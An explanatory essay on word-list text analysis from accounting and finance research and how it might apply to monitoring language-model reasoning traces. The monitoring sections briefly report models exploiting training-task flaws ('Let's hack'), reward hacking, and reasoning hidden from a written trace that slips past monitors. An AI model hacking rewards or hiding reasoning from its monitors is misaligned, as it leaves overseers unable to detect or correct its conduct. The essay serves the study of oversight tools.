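# Lessons from finance text mining for dictionary-based monitoring of AI reasoning

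## What is a word-list measure, and why apply one to AI reasoning?

A word-list measure scores a text by counting how many of its words appear on a fixed list. The list represents a quality such as negativity or uncertainty, and the score is usually the count divided by the total number of words in the text. Psychologists and sociologists began to automate this counting in the 1960s. Accounting and finance researchers adopted it in the 2000s and 2010s, chiefly to study company reports and financial news. A few AI researchers now count words in the text that a language model writes before it answers, hoping to learn when the answer deserves less trust.

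A simple uncertainty list might contain four words: *may*, *might*, *could* and *uncertain*. The sentence "The plant may open in May, but costs could rise" has ten words. Two of them, *may* and *could*, are on the list, so the uncertainty score is 2/10, or 20%. A program that ignores capital letters would also count the month and return 30%. Loughran and McDonald (2016), in *Textual Analysis in Accounting and Finance*, warn that anyone who makes this mistake will find an "astonishing seasonality" in the results.

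The score depends only on the word counts, so it would still be 20% if the ten words were shuffled into nonsense. Researchers call this a *bag-of-words* method. The program turns each text into a row of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, and discards the word order. Finance researchers call the resulting score *tone*. By definition, a report with a higher share of negative words has a more pessimistic tone, and one with a higher share of words like *may* and *could* has a more uncertain tone.

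Much of the finance work scores the 10-K, the annual report that most US public companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the SEC's investor guide, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, every 10-K covers the same topics in the same order, including the company's business, main risks, lawsuits and audited accounts. In one section, management's discussion and analysis, managers explain the year's results in their own words. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that the report is accurate, although the SEC does not vouch for it. The people who write a 10-K know more about the company than their readers do, usually want to sound confident, and face penalties if they lie.

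10-Ks are also useful to researchers because they are numerous and free to download. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) used 50,115 filings from 8,341 companies. That is too many annual reports for a person to read, but a computer can count the words in them.

### From punched cards to stock returns

Word counting by computer goes back to the General Inquirer, a program that Philip Stone and colleagues built at Harvard in the spring of 1961. *A Computer Approach to Content Analysis* (Stone and Hunt, 1963) describes how it worked. After an operator typed the text onto punched cards, the program split it into sentences and words, stripped endings such as *-ed* and *-ing*, and looked each word up in a dictionary of about 3,500 entries. For each word it found, it attached one or more category tags to the sentence. It listed the words it didn't find for the investigator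 to review.

The Harvard dictionary used 83 tags, such as "distress", "higher-status" and "death-theme", which reflected the interests of behavioural scientists at the time. One tag, "understate", covered words that connote doubt or uncertainty. Stone and Hunt took such words as a sign of a defensive style. The method has therefore included a category for uncertain language almost from the beginning.

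Social scientists had long sorted interviews, diplomatic notes and propaganda into categories by hand, but human coders can always rely on intuition. Computers appealed to them because every rule had to be spelled out, which made the work more rigorous and let another analyst repeat it exactly. In *The Beginnings of Content Analysis*, Rockwell and Sinclair describe a 1968 symposium in which three reviewers harshly criticised the program and the book about it. One of them, James Merriman, worried about researchers who put their hypotheses into the data and then pull them out again "like rabbits from a hat". That complaint applies to every word list since, because whoever picks the words settles much of what the text can show.

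Perhaps the best-known use of the Harvard dictionary in finance is Tetlock's 2007 paper, *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment*. Tetlock ran the General Inquirer on "Abreast of the Market", a daily *Wall Street Journal* column that explains what the stock market did the day before, for the years 1984 to 1999. The dictionary had 77 categories by then, and Tetlock reduced their daily counts to one number with principal components analysis, which finds the weighted mix of many variables that varies the most. The mix gave the most weight to four categories: negative words, weak words, words for failing, and words for falling. Tetlock called it pessimism. To avoid hindsight, he set each year's weights using only the previous year's columns.

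He then tested whether pessimism in the column predicted the next day's return on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, after allowing for recent returns, trading volume and volatility. When pessimism rose by one standard deviation, the next day's return was 8.1 basis points lower (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), which is more than the index gained on an average day. The market recovered 6.8 of those 8.1 points over the following four trading days. A dip that mostly reverses within a week looks more like a passing change in investors' mood or appetite for risk than a response to new bad news about companies, which should have kept prices down.

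Pessimism explained only about 1.5% of the variation in daily returns that Tetlock's other variables left unexplained, and the effect was much stronger in the 1990s than in the 1980s. Tetlock also acknowledged that the measure is crude. He gives the example of two sentences with opposite meanings, one denying that the economy is strong and the other denying that denial, which a pure category count cannot tell apart. The measure still picked up a signal, and because psychologists had drawn up the categories for other purposes, Tetlock could not have chosen the words to fit the stock market.

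Many others followed. In *Textual Analysis in Finance*, Loughran and McDonald (2020) attribute the growth to cheaper computing and the mass of text that had become available online. The field also acquired its own word lists, including one for uncertainty that Loughran and McDonald published in 2011 after finding that the Harvard list misclassified many ordinary financial words.

Finance researchers took up word counts partly in the hope that word choice would reveal what a speaker knows but doesn't mean to disclose. Loughran and McDonald's 2016 survey gives the example of a manager on a call with investors who unintentionally says *may*, *could* and *might* more than usual, perhaps signaling trouble at the firm. The same hope is the main reason to try the method on an AI model.

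### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Many current language models write at length before they answer. They restate the problem, try an approach, check it, and sometimes start again. This text is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the standard case for reading it. The paper describes a monitor as an automated system that reads the trace, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious or potentially harmful behaviour. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action, or have someone review it.

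There are several reasons to expect the trace to be informative. Korbak and colleagues argue that on a hard enough task, the model has to write out its working because the trace serves as its working memory. It often does so on easier tasks too. Training also tends to reward only the final answer, so the model is under no direct pressure to make the trace look respectable. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written phrases as blunt as "Let's hack" in their traces.

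A model can do some of its reasoning internally, so its written trace can look harmless while omitting the part that matters. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) adds that recent models can do more without any written reasoning, which already casts doubt on the future of monitoring traces. It distinguishes traces that omit the relevant information, traces that contain it in a form nobody can easily follow, and traces that state it clearly but that the monitor still misreads. A better word list could help only with the third kind.

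The monitor is nearly always another language model. Korbak and colleagues noted in 2025 that earlier work had mostly prompted less capable models to do this. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) defines chain-of-thought monitoring as one language model inspecting the reasoning of another. A language model that reads and labels text in this way, a *language-model judge*, can take account of negation, context and jargon, which a bag of words discards. Loughran and McDonald warned in 2016 that programs that tried to parse text more deeply might add more error than meaning. This was a reasonable concern then, but it applies much less now.

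One reason to count words is that an ordinary computer can do it for millions of traces without running a second model. Loughran and McDonald list other advantages in finance that also apply here. Once the word list is fixed, the researcher's judgement no longer affects the scoring, and anyone with the same list can reproduce the result. Anyone can also look up which words produced a high score and object to them.

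A language-model judge is less predictable than a word count. Yeadon and colleagues showed seven monitors the same faulty physics solutions twice and changed only the answer that the prompt certified as correct. When the certified answer matched the solution's own wrong conclusion, the share of solutions that the monitors flagged fell by 66 percentage points. A word count of the trace would have stayed the same, but it would not have measured whether the physics was right. A *word-list monitor*, a program that flags traces by counting listed words, is therefore plausibly useful only as a low-compute first pass over traces that nothing else would read, or as a cross-check on a judge.

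Even that role depends on a comparison that the finance researchers never made. They studied companies and newspapers, so applying their findings to reasoning traces is an inference that has to be tested against studies that count or label uncertainty language in traces. Executives write a 10-K for investors, with lawsuits in mind, while a model produces traces after training that mostly rewards the final answer. Wording that reveals an executive's worry may just be a stylistic habit in a model.

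### What the count is supposed to find

A count of words like *might* and *possibly* could serve three purposes, and it is easy to slide from one into another without noticing.

One use of a word-list measure is to predict wrong answers. The test is to count the words, mark the answers, and see whether the counts are related to correctness. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) reports that tentative words such as "might" and "could" were more common in models' incorrect responses than in their correct ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) gives some reason for caution, although it looked at final answers and not at reasoning traces. Models *hedged*, meaning that they used words that weaken commitment to a claim, in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. An alarm that went off at every hedge would therefore have missed three-quarters of the wrong answers.

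Another purpose is to measure how unsure the model is, which differs from whether its answer is correct, because a model can be confident and wrong or can guess correctly. Checking a measure of uncertainty requires other evidence of the model's state, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) follows these probabilities along the trace, without counting words, and finds that on mathematical and logical tasks, the way their spread changes strongly predicts whether the final answer is correct.

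*SELFDOUBT* (2026) counts the hedging and checking phrases in a reasoning trace and turns their ratio into an uncertainty score. The ratio is meant to give less weight to doubt that the model goes on to resolve. The method builds a separate vocabulary for each model, because models do not all express doubt in the same words and a fixed list can miss a particular model's phrasing.

Most of the evidence on word counts concerns wrong answers and uncertainty. Much less concerns misconduct, which is what makes monitoring urgent. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) lists things a monitor should be able to infer, including deception and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Uncertainty words seem poorly suited to detecting such misconduct, because a model that has settled on cheating has no need to sound tentative. A list of incriminating phrases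 would catch "Let's hack" but miss the same plan in blander language.

Finance offers a loose parallel in work by Hoberg and Lewis, which Loughran and McDonald describe in their 2020 review. Hoberg and Lewis compared the vocabulary of companies that the SEC had accused of misreporting with that of similar companies. They fitted a fraud score to filings from 1997 to 2001, and the score helped predict misstatements in filings from 2002 to 2010. They could do this because the SEC publishes its accusations.

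AI researchers have nothing so convenient. Yeadon and colleagues point out that deployed models rarely misbehave on demand, and that misbehaviour planted by a researcher may not resemble the real thing. They study mistakes in physics reasoning as a stand-in, and are most interested in the 24 of 237 solutions that reached the right answer through a false step. A monitor that only predicts wrong answers would not flag any of them.

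## How is a list of uncertainty words built and turned into a score?

An uncertainty list can be as short as six words. In 2006 the accounting researcher Feng Li tried to measure how much risk company managers expected by counting six words in their annual reports. Jegadeesh and Wu's *Word Power* lists them as *risk*, *risks*, *risky*, *uncertain*, *uncertainty* and *uncertainties*. Managers arguably have more freedom in their prose than in their accounts, so the prose might contain information that the accounts don't.

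Li counted risk words in 34,180 10-Ks filed between 1994 and 2005. LeCompte's *Measuring Company Management Sentiment* summarises the results. When a company's use of risk words rose from one year to the next, its later earnings and share returns tended to be lower, more so after a large increase. On past data, an investor who bought shares in companies with small increases and bet against those with large ones would have earned over 10% a year more than standard measures of risk could explain. Analysts were slow to adjust their earnings forecasts.

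A fall in the count did not predict higher earnings. LeCompte suggests this is because managers always try to avoid lawsuits. If so, a company would add a warning when trouble appeared but have little reason to delete it when the trouble passed.

Li sensibly compared each company's count with its own count a year earlier. A bank writes about credit risk every year because it lends money, so a high count is little evidence of whether this year is worse than last. The method's weakness is its short word list. A manager can write pages about contingencies, fluctuating prices and things that might go wrong without using any of the six words.

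### Turning a filing into words

Loughran and McDonald wanted their 2011 lists to reflect the words that managers use. They started with every 10-K in the SEC's electronic archive from 1994 to 2008, a total of 121,217 documents. After they dropped companies without usable stock-market data, among others, 50,115 filings remained for their statistical tests.

A raw filing contains a lot besides prose, so the program described in the *Internet Appendix for "When is a Liability not a Liability?"* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) cleans it first. The program deletes, in order, embedded pictures (stored as very long strings of characters), the SEC's standard first page, exhibits, tables and HTML formatting code. It then splits the remaining text into *tokens*, which are runs of two or more letters, with hyphens allowed. For each token found in a master dictionary, it adds one to that word's count.

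Loughran and McDonald removed the exhibits because they contain template language. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting, most 10-Ks include a standard certificate from the chief executive that contains the words *untrue*, *omit*, *weaknesses* and *fraud*, whether or not the company is honest. Loughran and McDonald report that their main conclusions hold with the exhibits left in, but the precaution makes sense for any text with standard parts. For instance, a reasoning trace that begins by copying the question will contain the question's uncertainty words as well as the model's own.

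The program deletes a table only if more than 25% of its non-blank characters are numbers, because some companies put ordinary paragraphs inside table code. Loughran and McDonald's 2016 survey cites Potomac Electric Power, which put all the text of its 2004 filing inside table code, so deleting every table would have left almost nothing to analyze. Errors from mistakenly deleting text are also not random, since the tidiness of a filing's code varies with the size of the company and the year.

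The master dictionary determines what counts as a word, and most of its entries belong to no category. Loughran and McDonald started with 2of12inf, a free English word list that includes plurals and inflected verb forms but not names, abbreviations or acronyms. They then added more than 800 words they found in 10-Ks.

The dictionary affects every score because it also sets the denominator. In the University of Notre Dame's *10X Summaries*, a file of ready-made counts for each filing, the total word count includes only tokens that appear in the master dictionary, which excludes numbers and unknown abbreviations. This makes little difference in prose, but a mathematical reasoning trace may consist largely of symbols. Three uses of *might* would then produce a much higher percentage than in an essay of equal length.

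### Deciding which words are uncertain

Loughran and McDonald then examined every word that appeared in at least 5% of the documents and judged its most likely meaning in a financial report, given how companies use the word. This step depends on the researcher's opinion. They accept that no list can assign each word to the right category every time, because many English words have several meanings.

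They then added the other forms of each chosen word by hand. If *accident* is on a list, *accidents*, *accidental* and *accidentally* probably belong there too. Many text programs instead use *stemming*, which cuts off endings by rule and treats all words with the same root as one word. Stemming is quick, but it merges words that differ in meaning, such as *odd* (strange) and *odds* (probabilities), or *bitter* (a taste or mood) and *bitters* (a cocktail ingredient). Most of the listed words that fall below the 5% threshold were included because they are inflections of a word above it.

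Inflected forms make a word list look more varied than it is. Jegadeesh and Wu traced the words on the 2011 lists back to their roots, which reduced 2,337 negative words to 716 and 353 positive words to 122. They also did this by hand, and treated *defend* and *defendant* as separate roots. At a similar ratio, a list of 285 words would have about 90 distinct roots.

The Loughran-McDonald uncertainty list had 285 words in 2011. The words denote imprecision in general, not only risk. Li's six words were about danger, but the Loughran-McDonald list also includes *approximate*, and a company with "approximate" figures may have nothing to worry about. A high score can therefore mean that the managers are anxious, that the business is hard to predict, or that the report uses rounded numbers.

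Two smaller lists cover *modal* words, which express how possible or necessary something is. Loughran and McDonald extended an existing classification of modal verbs to include other words that convey a level of confidence. The table gives the size of each list in 2011 and its average share of the words in the 50,115 filings.

| List | Words | Examples | Average share of a 10-K | Standard deviation |
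|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 285 | *contingency*, *depend*, *fluctuate*, *indefinite* | 1.20% | 0.32 points |
| Weak modal | 27 | *could*, *depending*, *might*, *possibly* | 0.43% | 0.21 points |
| Strong modal | 19 | *always*, *highest*, *must*, *will* | 0.26% | 0.11 points |

The lists overlap. *Volatility* is both negative and uncertain, and *may* is both uncertain and weakly modal. Many words appear on two or more of the negative, uncertainty and litigious lists. sentibank's *MASTER*, a guide to the dictionary from an open collection of such lists, gives the size of the 2011 version as 3,752 words, which is the sum of the six lists with shared words counted more than once.

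The overlap matters when someone uses several scores together, because a document may score high on both uncertainty and weak modal words just because the same words count toward both. Weak modal words average 0.43% of the words in a 10-K, so if all 27 are also on the uncertainty list, they make up about a third of the uncertainty count.

### Should people or data pick the words?

Loughran and McDonald could have used a program to choose the words, without anyone having to judge what a word like *contingency* means. The program would take an outcome, such as the change in a company's share price after each filing, and keep the words that best predicted it. In their 2020 review, they concede that such a program should find words that predict share prices better than any fixed list.

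They still picked the words by hand, and made the lists long. A short list of the words that worked best is easy to tune until the results look impressive, and companies could more easily avoid the words on it. Their deeper objection is that a word can predict an outcome without having anything to do with tone. A program that picks single words has more than 80,000 to choose from, and some will stand out only because they identify an industry, or a single company that had a spectacular year. When Purda and Skillicorn searched 10-Ks for words that predict fraud, the most useful words included *at*, *as*, *it*, *or*, *on* and *may*. Perhaps these words reflect how people write when they are hiding something, but no one would have put *at* on a list of fraud words in advance.

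A later experiment by Ke, Kelly and Xiu shows that hand-picking can miss relevant words. Their program learned positive and negative words from Dow Jones news articles and matching share prices. They trained it 14 times on overlapping periods, and nine words came out negative every time: *shortfall*, *downgrade*, *disappointing*, *auditor*, *tumble*, *blame*, *hurt*, *plunge* and *slowdown*. The Loughran-McDonald negative list already included five of these but not the other four.

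The other four words show that the hand-picked list suited the filings it came from, while the program's choices suited newspapers. *Auditor* is negative in a newspaper but neutral in a 10-K, where every company names its auditor. *Tumble*, *blame* and *plunge* are clearly negative, but they are too dramatic for annual reports and fell short of the 5% threshold. *Tumble* appeared only 371 times in several decades of filings, compared with 140,029 times for *slowdown*.

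Researchers have tried both approaches to measure uncertainty. Manela and Moreira trained a program to find words on the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* that rose and fell with the VIX, an index of how much the stock market is expected to swing, calculated from option prices. Applying the result required only old newspapers, so they could estimate uncertainty back to 1890, a century before the VIX existed. As expected, their index peaks in the crash of 1929 and the financial crisis of 2008, but it is surprisingly low after the attack on Pearl Harbor and during the oil embargo of 1973.

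Baker, Bloom and Davis used a few words they chose themselves. Their index counts articles in ten large American newspapers that contain *economic* or *economy*, *uncertain* or *uncertainty*, and at least one policy term such as *Congress*, *deficit* or *Federal Reserve*. The index rises sharply around the 11 September attacks, both Gulf wars and the 2011 dispute over the US debt ceiling. Requiring all three kinds of word in the same article is a simple way to restore some of the context that a plain word count loses, and anyone can see why an article was counted.

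Neither record is conclusive. Loughran and McDonald are sceptical of word lists picked from data because, in their experience, these lists tend to perform poorly on new data, but they are defending their own method. Gentzkow, Kelly and Taddy, who reviewed the same field, expect machine learning to prove better eventually.

Researchers can build a data-driven word list for reasoning traces by marking thousands of answers right or wrong and letting a program find the words that go with mistakes. As in finance, the danger is that some of these words have nothing to do with uncertainty. If a model is bad at geometry, *triangle* will predict errors very well without indicating whether the model is unsure.

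### The simple score and its blind spots

The average 10-K in the sample had about 50,000 words, so the average uncertainty score of 1.20% means about 600 uncertainty words. A report of the same length with a score one standard deviation higher would have about 760.

This score is much more reliable for a long document such as a 10-K than for a short text. If each word independently had a 1.2% probability of being an uncertainty word, the count in a 50,000-word report would typically vary by about 24 words through chance alone. The typical difference between companies is 160 words, so most of it must be real. In a 500-word passage, the expected count is 6 and chance variation is about 2.4 words, but the typical difference between companies, scaled to that length, is only 1.6 words. The score of a single short reasoning trace would therefore be mostly noise unless traces differ far more than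 annual reports do.

The management's discussion and analysis section has an average score of 1.56%, higher than the whole report's. Its spread is also much wider, at 0.62 points, probably in part because the section is shorter.

A raw percentage is also not adjusted for what is normal in a company's industry. In the *Internet Appendix*, Loughran and McDonald try adjusting their negative-word score by subtracting the industry's average for the previous year from the company's percentage, then dividing by the industry's standard deviation for that year. A company at 1.5% would score 1 if its industry had averaged 1.2% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Their main results were much the same with or without the adjustment. It would matter more for a monitor that compared reasoning traces from a proof with traces from a medical question.

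Negation is a harder problem, and Loughran and McDonald adjust for it only when they count positive words. They treat a positive word as negated if one of six words (*no*, *not*, *none*, *neither*, *never*, *nobody*) appears within the three words before it. They limit the adjustment to positive words because managers often express bad news by negating a positive word, as in "did not benefit", but rarely express good news by negating a negative one, as in "not downgraded". Some words also remain negative in any context. For example, readers who learn that someone's felony conviction was overturned still learn that there was a conviction.

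The published counts use a slightly wider window of four words and list negated cases separately, so researchers can subtract them from the positive total. According to the University of Notre Dame page, most of the negations that matter are too subtle for this kind of algorithm to catch.

Uncertainty words get no adjustment for negation, so even "no uncertainty" raises the score. This may do little harm in 10-Ks, where lawyers discourage promises of certainty. It is riskier in reasoning traces, where a model often raises a doubt and then dismisses it. For example, "so it can't possibly be negative" expresses confidence, but a plain count would score *possibly* as a hedge. The six-word rule would miss this case too, because *can't* isn't one of the six.

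### Why a few words decide the score

In almost any large body of text, a few words are extremely common and most are rare. Under *Zipf's law*, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often as the first. In company filings, the five most common words are *the*, *of*, *and*, *to* and *in*.

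The same pattern appears within a word list. Loughran and McDonald's 2016 survey reports that the 25 most common negative words, about 1% of a list of 2,329, make up about 44% of all the negative words in company filings. Zipf's law predicts this closely. If frequencies followed it exactly, the share of the top 25 would be

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/25) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/2,329) ≈ 3.82 ÷ 8.33 ≈ 46%.

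By the same calculation, the top ten words in a list of 285 make up about 47% of the count, so they would account for nearly half of an uncertainty score. A longer list covers more rare words but hardly changes the score.

One badly chosen common word can distort a score more than a hundred badly chosen rare ones. Loughran and McDonald advise anyone who publishes a word count to report which words contributed most to it, so that readers can judge whether those words mean what the category name implies. This takes little effort and would be just as useful for monitoring reasoning traces.

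### Giving rare words more weight

The other response is to change the arithmetic. In the 10-K sample, *loss* appears 1.79 million times and *aggravates* appears 10 times. A simple count gives *loss* 179,000 times as much influence, which is hard to justify. Loughran and McDonald therefore also scored documents with *term weighting*, a method from the study of search engines. Its usual label is *tf.idf*, for "term frequency, inverse document frequency". The weight of word *i* in document *j* is

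**wᵢⱼ = [(1 + log tfᵢⱼ) ÷ (1 + log aⱼ)] × log(N ÷ dfᵢ)**

if the word appears in the document at least once, and zero if it doesn't. The symbols mean:

- tfᵢⱼ is the number of times word *i* appears in document *j*.
- aⱼ is the average word count in document *j*, that is, how often each distinct word appears in it on average.
- N is the number of documents in the whole collection.
- dfᵢ is the number of those documents that contain word *i* at least once.

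The logarithms are natural ones, judging by the paper's own example. Adding up the weights of all the listed words gives the document's score.

The first part of the formula limits the effect of repetition, so the tenth use of a word adds much less than the first. Dividing by 1 + log aⱼ corrects for length, since words repeat more in long documents. The last part, log(N ÷ dfᵢ), discounts common words. It is large for a word that few documents contain and zero for a word that all of them contain.

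Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents. A common word appears in 900 of them and a rare word in 50. One report uses each word ten times, and the average distinct word in that report appears five times. The first part of the formula is the same for both words:

(1 + log 10) ÷ (1 + log 5) = 3.30 ÷ 2.61 = 1.27.

The discount gives the two words very different weights. For the common word it is log(1,000 ÷ 900) = 0.105, which gives a weight of 1.27 × 0.105 = 0.13. For the rare word it is log(1,000 ÷ 50) = 3.00, which gives a weight of 3.79 when calculated from unrounded figures. A simple count would treat the two words equally, but here the rare word has about 28 times the weight of the common one. Even if the report used the common word 100 times instead of ten, its weight would rise only from 0.13 to 0.23.

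This helps if common words are on the list by mistake, because the formula gives them almost no weight, but it helps less if those words matter. Words like *may* and *could* probably appear in nearly every 10-K, so they would add almost nothing to the score, even for a report that used them twice as often as any other. The score would depend instead on unusual words that a company might have used only once. Anyone measuring whether a writer is hedging more than usual therefore has reason to keep the ordinary hedges.

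The evidence that weighting helps is mixed. Loughran and McDonald found that weighting fitted share-price reactions better than simple percentages. *Measuring qualitative information in capital markets research*, a later comparison of tone measures, found that giving common words less weight improved little on counting every word equally. In 2016 Loughran and McDonald warned that the many available weighting formulas give researchers too much freedom to pick the one that produces the result they want.

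Jegadeesh and Wu keep the hand-picked words but set each word's weight by how share prices reacted to past 10-Ks that contained it. The resulting document scores have little correlation with tf.idf scores built from the same words. They conclude that the choice of weights matters at least as much as the choice of list. Publishing a list is therefore not enough to make a measure reproducible, because two people who use the same list with different weights can rank the same documents quite differently.

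### Keeping the list up to date

Loughran and McDonald update the dictionary every two years. They search new filings for tokens that the dictionary lacks and decide by hand which ones to add. McDonald says in his working notes, *Documentation for Stage Two Parsing for the LoughranMcDonald_MasterDictionary*, that he has considered tokens that occur at least 100 times. The program now also deletes many names and stock-market ticker symbols before it counts. Names can distort a score badly. Loughran and McDonald point out that if *best* is a positive word, every mention of the retailer Best Buy will count as positive.

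McDonald also removed words from the list. His notes record that he removed *casualty* on 3 October 2012 and *casualties* on 23 April 2013. He probably did so because the word usually refers to a type of insurance in a 10-K. The plural stayed on the list for more than six months after the singular was removed, a delay that comes from managing inflections by hand. When he removed the plural, McDonald noted that the web version did not yet reflect the change, so the public list differed from the authors' own list for a while.

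University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024) now labels each word in a category with the year it was added. A minus sign before the year means the word was removed from the category in that year's version. A researcher can therefore reconstruct an old list and check whether a result depends on later edits.

The dictionary has come to cover more subjects, but its uncertainty list has grown little. The 2014 version had 297 uncertainty words, only 12 more than in 2011, according to *Loughran and McDonald Sentiment Word Lists*, part of the documentation for the text-analysis package quanteda. The litigious list grew from 731 to 903 words over the same period. In 2015, Loughran, McDonald and Andriy Bodnaruk added a seventh category, with 184 words such as *required* and *obligations* that suggest a company has little financial flexibility. *Measuring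 Firm Complexity* contributed a separate list of 374 words, such as *leases* and *swaps*, that indicate a complicated business.

The dictionary now includes new words from companies' calls with investors as well as from 10-Ks, and since 2018 it has also included a few common abbreviations. According to sentibank, the 2022 version had 86,531 words, of which 3,876 belonged to at least one of the seven sentiment categories. The rest, more than 95% of the dictionary, are there only so that the program can recognise them as words and include them in the total word count.

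## What goes wrong when the list comes from another field?

McDonald could fix the problem with *casualty* by deleting one word, but a list from another field can be wrong about most of what it counts. Finance researchers for years used the Harvard list, which came from psychology and sociology. In those fields a word like *liability* or *cost* plausibly signals something unpleasant, but in a 10-K it is usually a heading in the accounts.

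In their 2011 paper, Loughran and McDonald expanded the Harvard list's 2,005 negative words to 4,187 by adding inflected forms, then counted them in 50,115 10-Ks containing 2.5 billion words. They judged that 73.8% of the resulting "negative" count came from words that are not usually negative in financial text.

Seven words (*tax*, *costs*, *loss*, *capital*, *cost*, *expense* and *expenses*) made up more than a quarter of the negative words counted with the Harvard list, and of these only *loss* is bad news. *Vice* mostly came from "vice-president", *board* from "board of directors" and *foreign* from descriptions of business abroad. The list also lacked words that should worry an investor, such as *felony*, *litigation*, *misstatement* and *restated*. Only 1,121 of the 2,337 words on the finance negative list are also on the Harvard list.

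The 73.8% figure depends on the opinion of two researchers who were proposing a replacement, but much of it is easy to check. Of the 30 most common Harvard words in the filings, 25 are not on the finance list, and those 25 make up almost half of the total count. Few readers would call *depreciation* or *vice* a sign of pessimism in an annual report.

Diction, a text-analysis program with its own lists of optimistic and pessimistic words, did no better. *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis* (Loughran and McDonald, 2015) estimates that about 83% of the optimistic words and 70% of the pessimistic words Diction counted in 10-Ks were likely misclassified. The optimistic words included *respect*, *security*, *power* and *authority*. In a 10-K, a "security" is normally a share or a bond, and "respect" probably comes from "with respect to". The negations *not* and *no* made up more than 45%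 of the pessimistic count.

*The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis (Digest Summary)* (Larocco, 2015) reports a test that compared Diction's scores with the Loughran-McDonald scores on 77,158 10-Ks from 1994 to 2012. Diction's optimism score had a slight negative correlation with the Loughran-McDonald positive score, so the two were very unlikely to have been measuring the same thing. The two negative scores were highly correlated, even though most of Diction's pessimistic words were misclassified.

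The harm from misclassified words depends on how much their frequency varies between documents and on what it correlates with. The share of misclassified words is therefore a poor measure of that harm. If every company used *tax* at the same rate, the word would raise every score equally and leave the ranking of companies unchanged.

### Random error shrinks the effect

Suppose that the true negativity of a report, T, affects the company's share return, and that each extra unit of T changes the return by β. The researcher can't observe T. The word list gives a score S = T + e, where e is an error unrelated to T and to everything else that moves the return. If the researcher then fits a straight line of returns against S, the estimated slope will on average be

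**β × Var(T) ÷ [Var(T) + Var(e)]**

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is below 1 whenever there is any error, so the estimate shrinks towards zero. Statisticians call this *attenuation*. It happens because some reports score high only by accident, and their share prices have no reason to fall.

For example, suppose the true share of negative words has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points across companies, and each extra point lowers the return by 0.2 points. If misclassified words add random variation with the same standard deviation, the estimate captures 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25), or half, of the true effect, which is 0.1 points. If the random variation has a standard deviation of 1 point instead, the estimate captures 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1), or a fifth, which is 0.04 points. Collecting more reports makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct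 this error.

The published figures for the Harvard list roughly fit this account. Its score has a standard deviation of 0.76 points across 10-Ks, against 0.55 for the finance negative list. If the finance score were a perfect measure and the rest of the Harvard score's variance were pure noise, the fraction of that variance that is signal would be 0.55² ÷ 0.76², or 0.52, and the two scores would correlate at √0.52, or 0.72. The actual correlation was 0.70. The match is partly luck, because the finance score is not a perfect measure and the Harvard list lacks half of the finance list's words.

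Short texts cause attenuation even if every word on the list is right. The earlier figures for a 500-word passage were 2.4 words of chance variation and 1.6 of real difference. With those figures, a regression would recover 1.6² ÷ (1.6² + 2.4²) of the real effect, which is less than a third.

Even random misclassification can push a regression estimate away from zero when there are several explanatory variables, or when a nonlinear model is used for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an AI model's answer is right. Researchers often assume that error can only weaken a result (attenuation), so a result that survives must be real. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) call this a widespread misconception in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*. Attenuation is guaranteed only for a linear regression with one explanatory variable and random errors.

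### Systematic error measures something else

Errors that follow a pattern are worse. *Mine* is on the Harvard negative list, presumably because of the explosive. In the 1999 10-K of Coeur d'Alene Mines Corporation, it accounted for more than 25% of the Harvard negative words. It was also the most common Harvard negative word in the precious metals and coal industries, where it refers to the places companies dig.

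The Harvard list also counts ordinary terms from other industries as negative. *Cancer* was the tenth most common Harvard negative word among drug companies, and *crude* was the seventh among oil companies. *Tire* was in the top 20 for car makers. For banks, the most common by far was *capital*, even though banks generally want more of it.

A Harvard score therefore partly records which industry a company belongs to. If the price of gold falls in the weeks when mining companies file their reports, their shares will fall too, and "negative tone" will seem to have predicted it. A researcher can control for industry, as Loughran and McDonald did by including 48 industry indicators in their regressions. This removes the average difference in scores between miners and banks, but not the difference between a mining company that names its mines on every page and one that doesn't.

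A tool can be accurate overall and still have this fault. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested Perspective, a program that labels online comments as toxic. On 448,000 comments from news sites, it agreed with human readers 92% of the time, but its mistakes were disproportionately common in comments that disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. When the researchers used its labels to study how toxicity relates to the number of likes a comment receives, they found a small negative relationship, but they detected none when they used the human labels.

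TeBlunthuis and colleagues expect systematic errors whenever a tool made for one context is used in another. They wrote about trained classifiers but say the argument extends to dictionaries. Of the 48 studies they reviewed, 85% reported how accurate the classifier was, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

### How much did the better list help?

Loughran and McDonald compared the two negative lists using share returns over four days, starting on the day a company filed its 10-K. They subtracted the return of the whole market and adjusted for company size, trading volume, recent performance and several other factors. The table gives the *t-statistic* for each list, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. By convention, a value above about 2 or below about -2 is statistically significant. A negative value here means that more negative words went with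 lower returns.

| Text and scoring method | Harvard list | Finance negative list |
|---|---|---|
| Full 10-K, simple percentage | −1.35 | −2.64 |
| Full 10-K, term weighting | −3.16 | −3.11 |
| Management's discussion only, simple percentage | 0.35 | −0.68 |
| Management's discussion only, term weighting | −1.96 | −1.96 |

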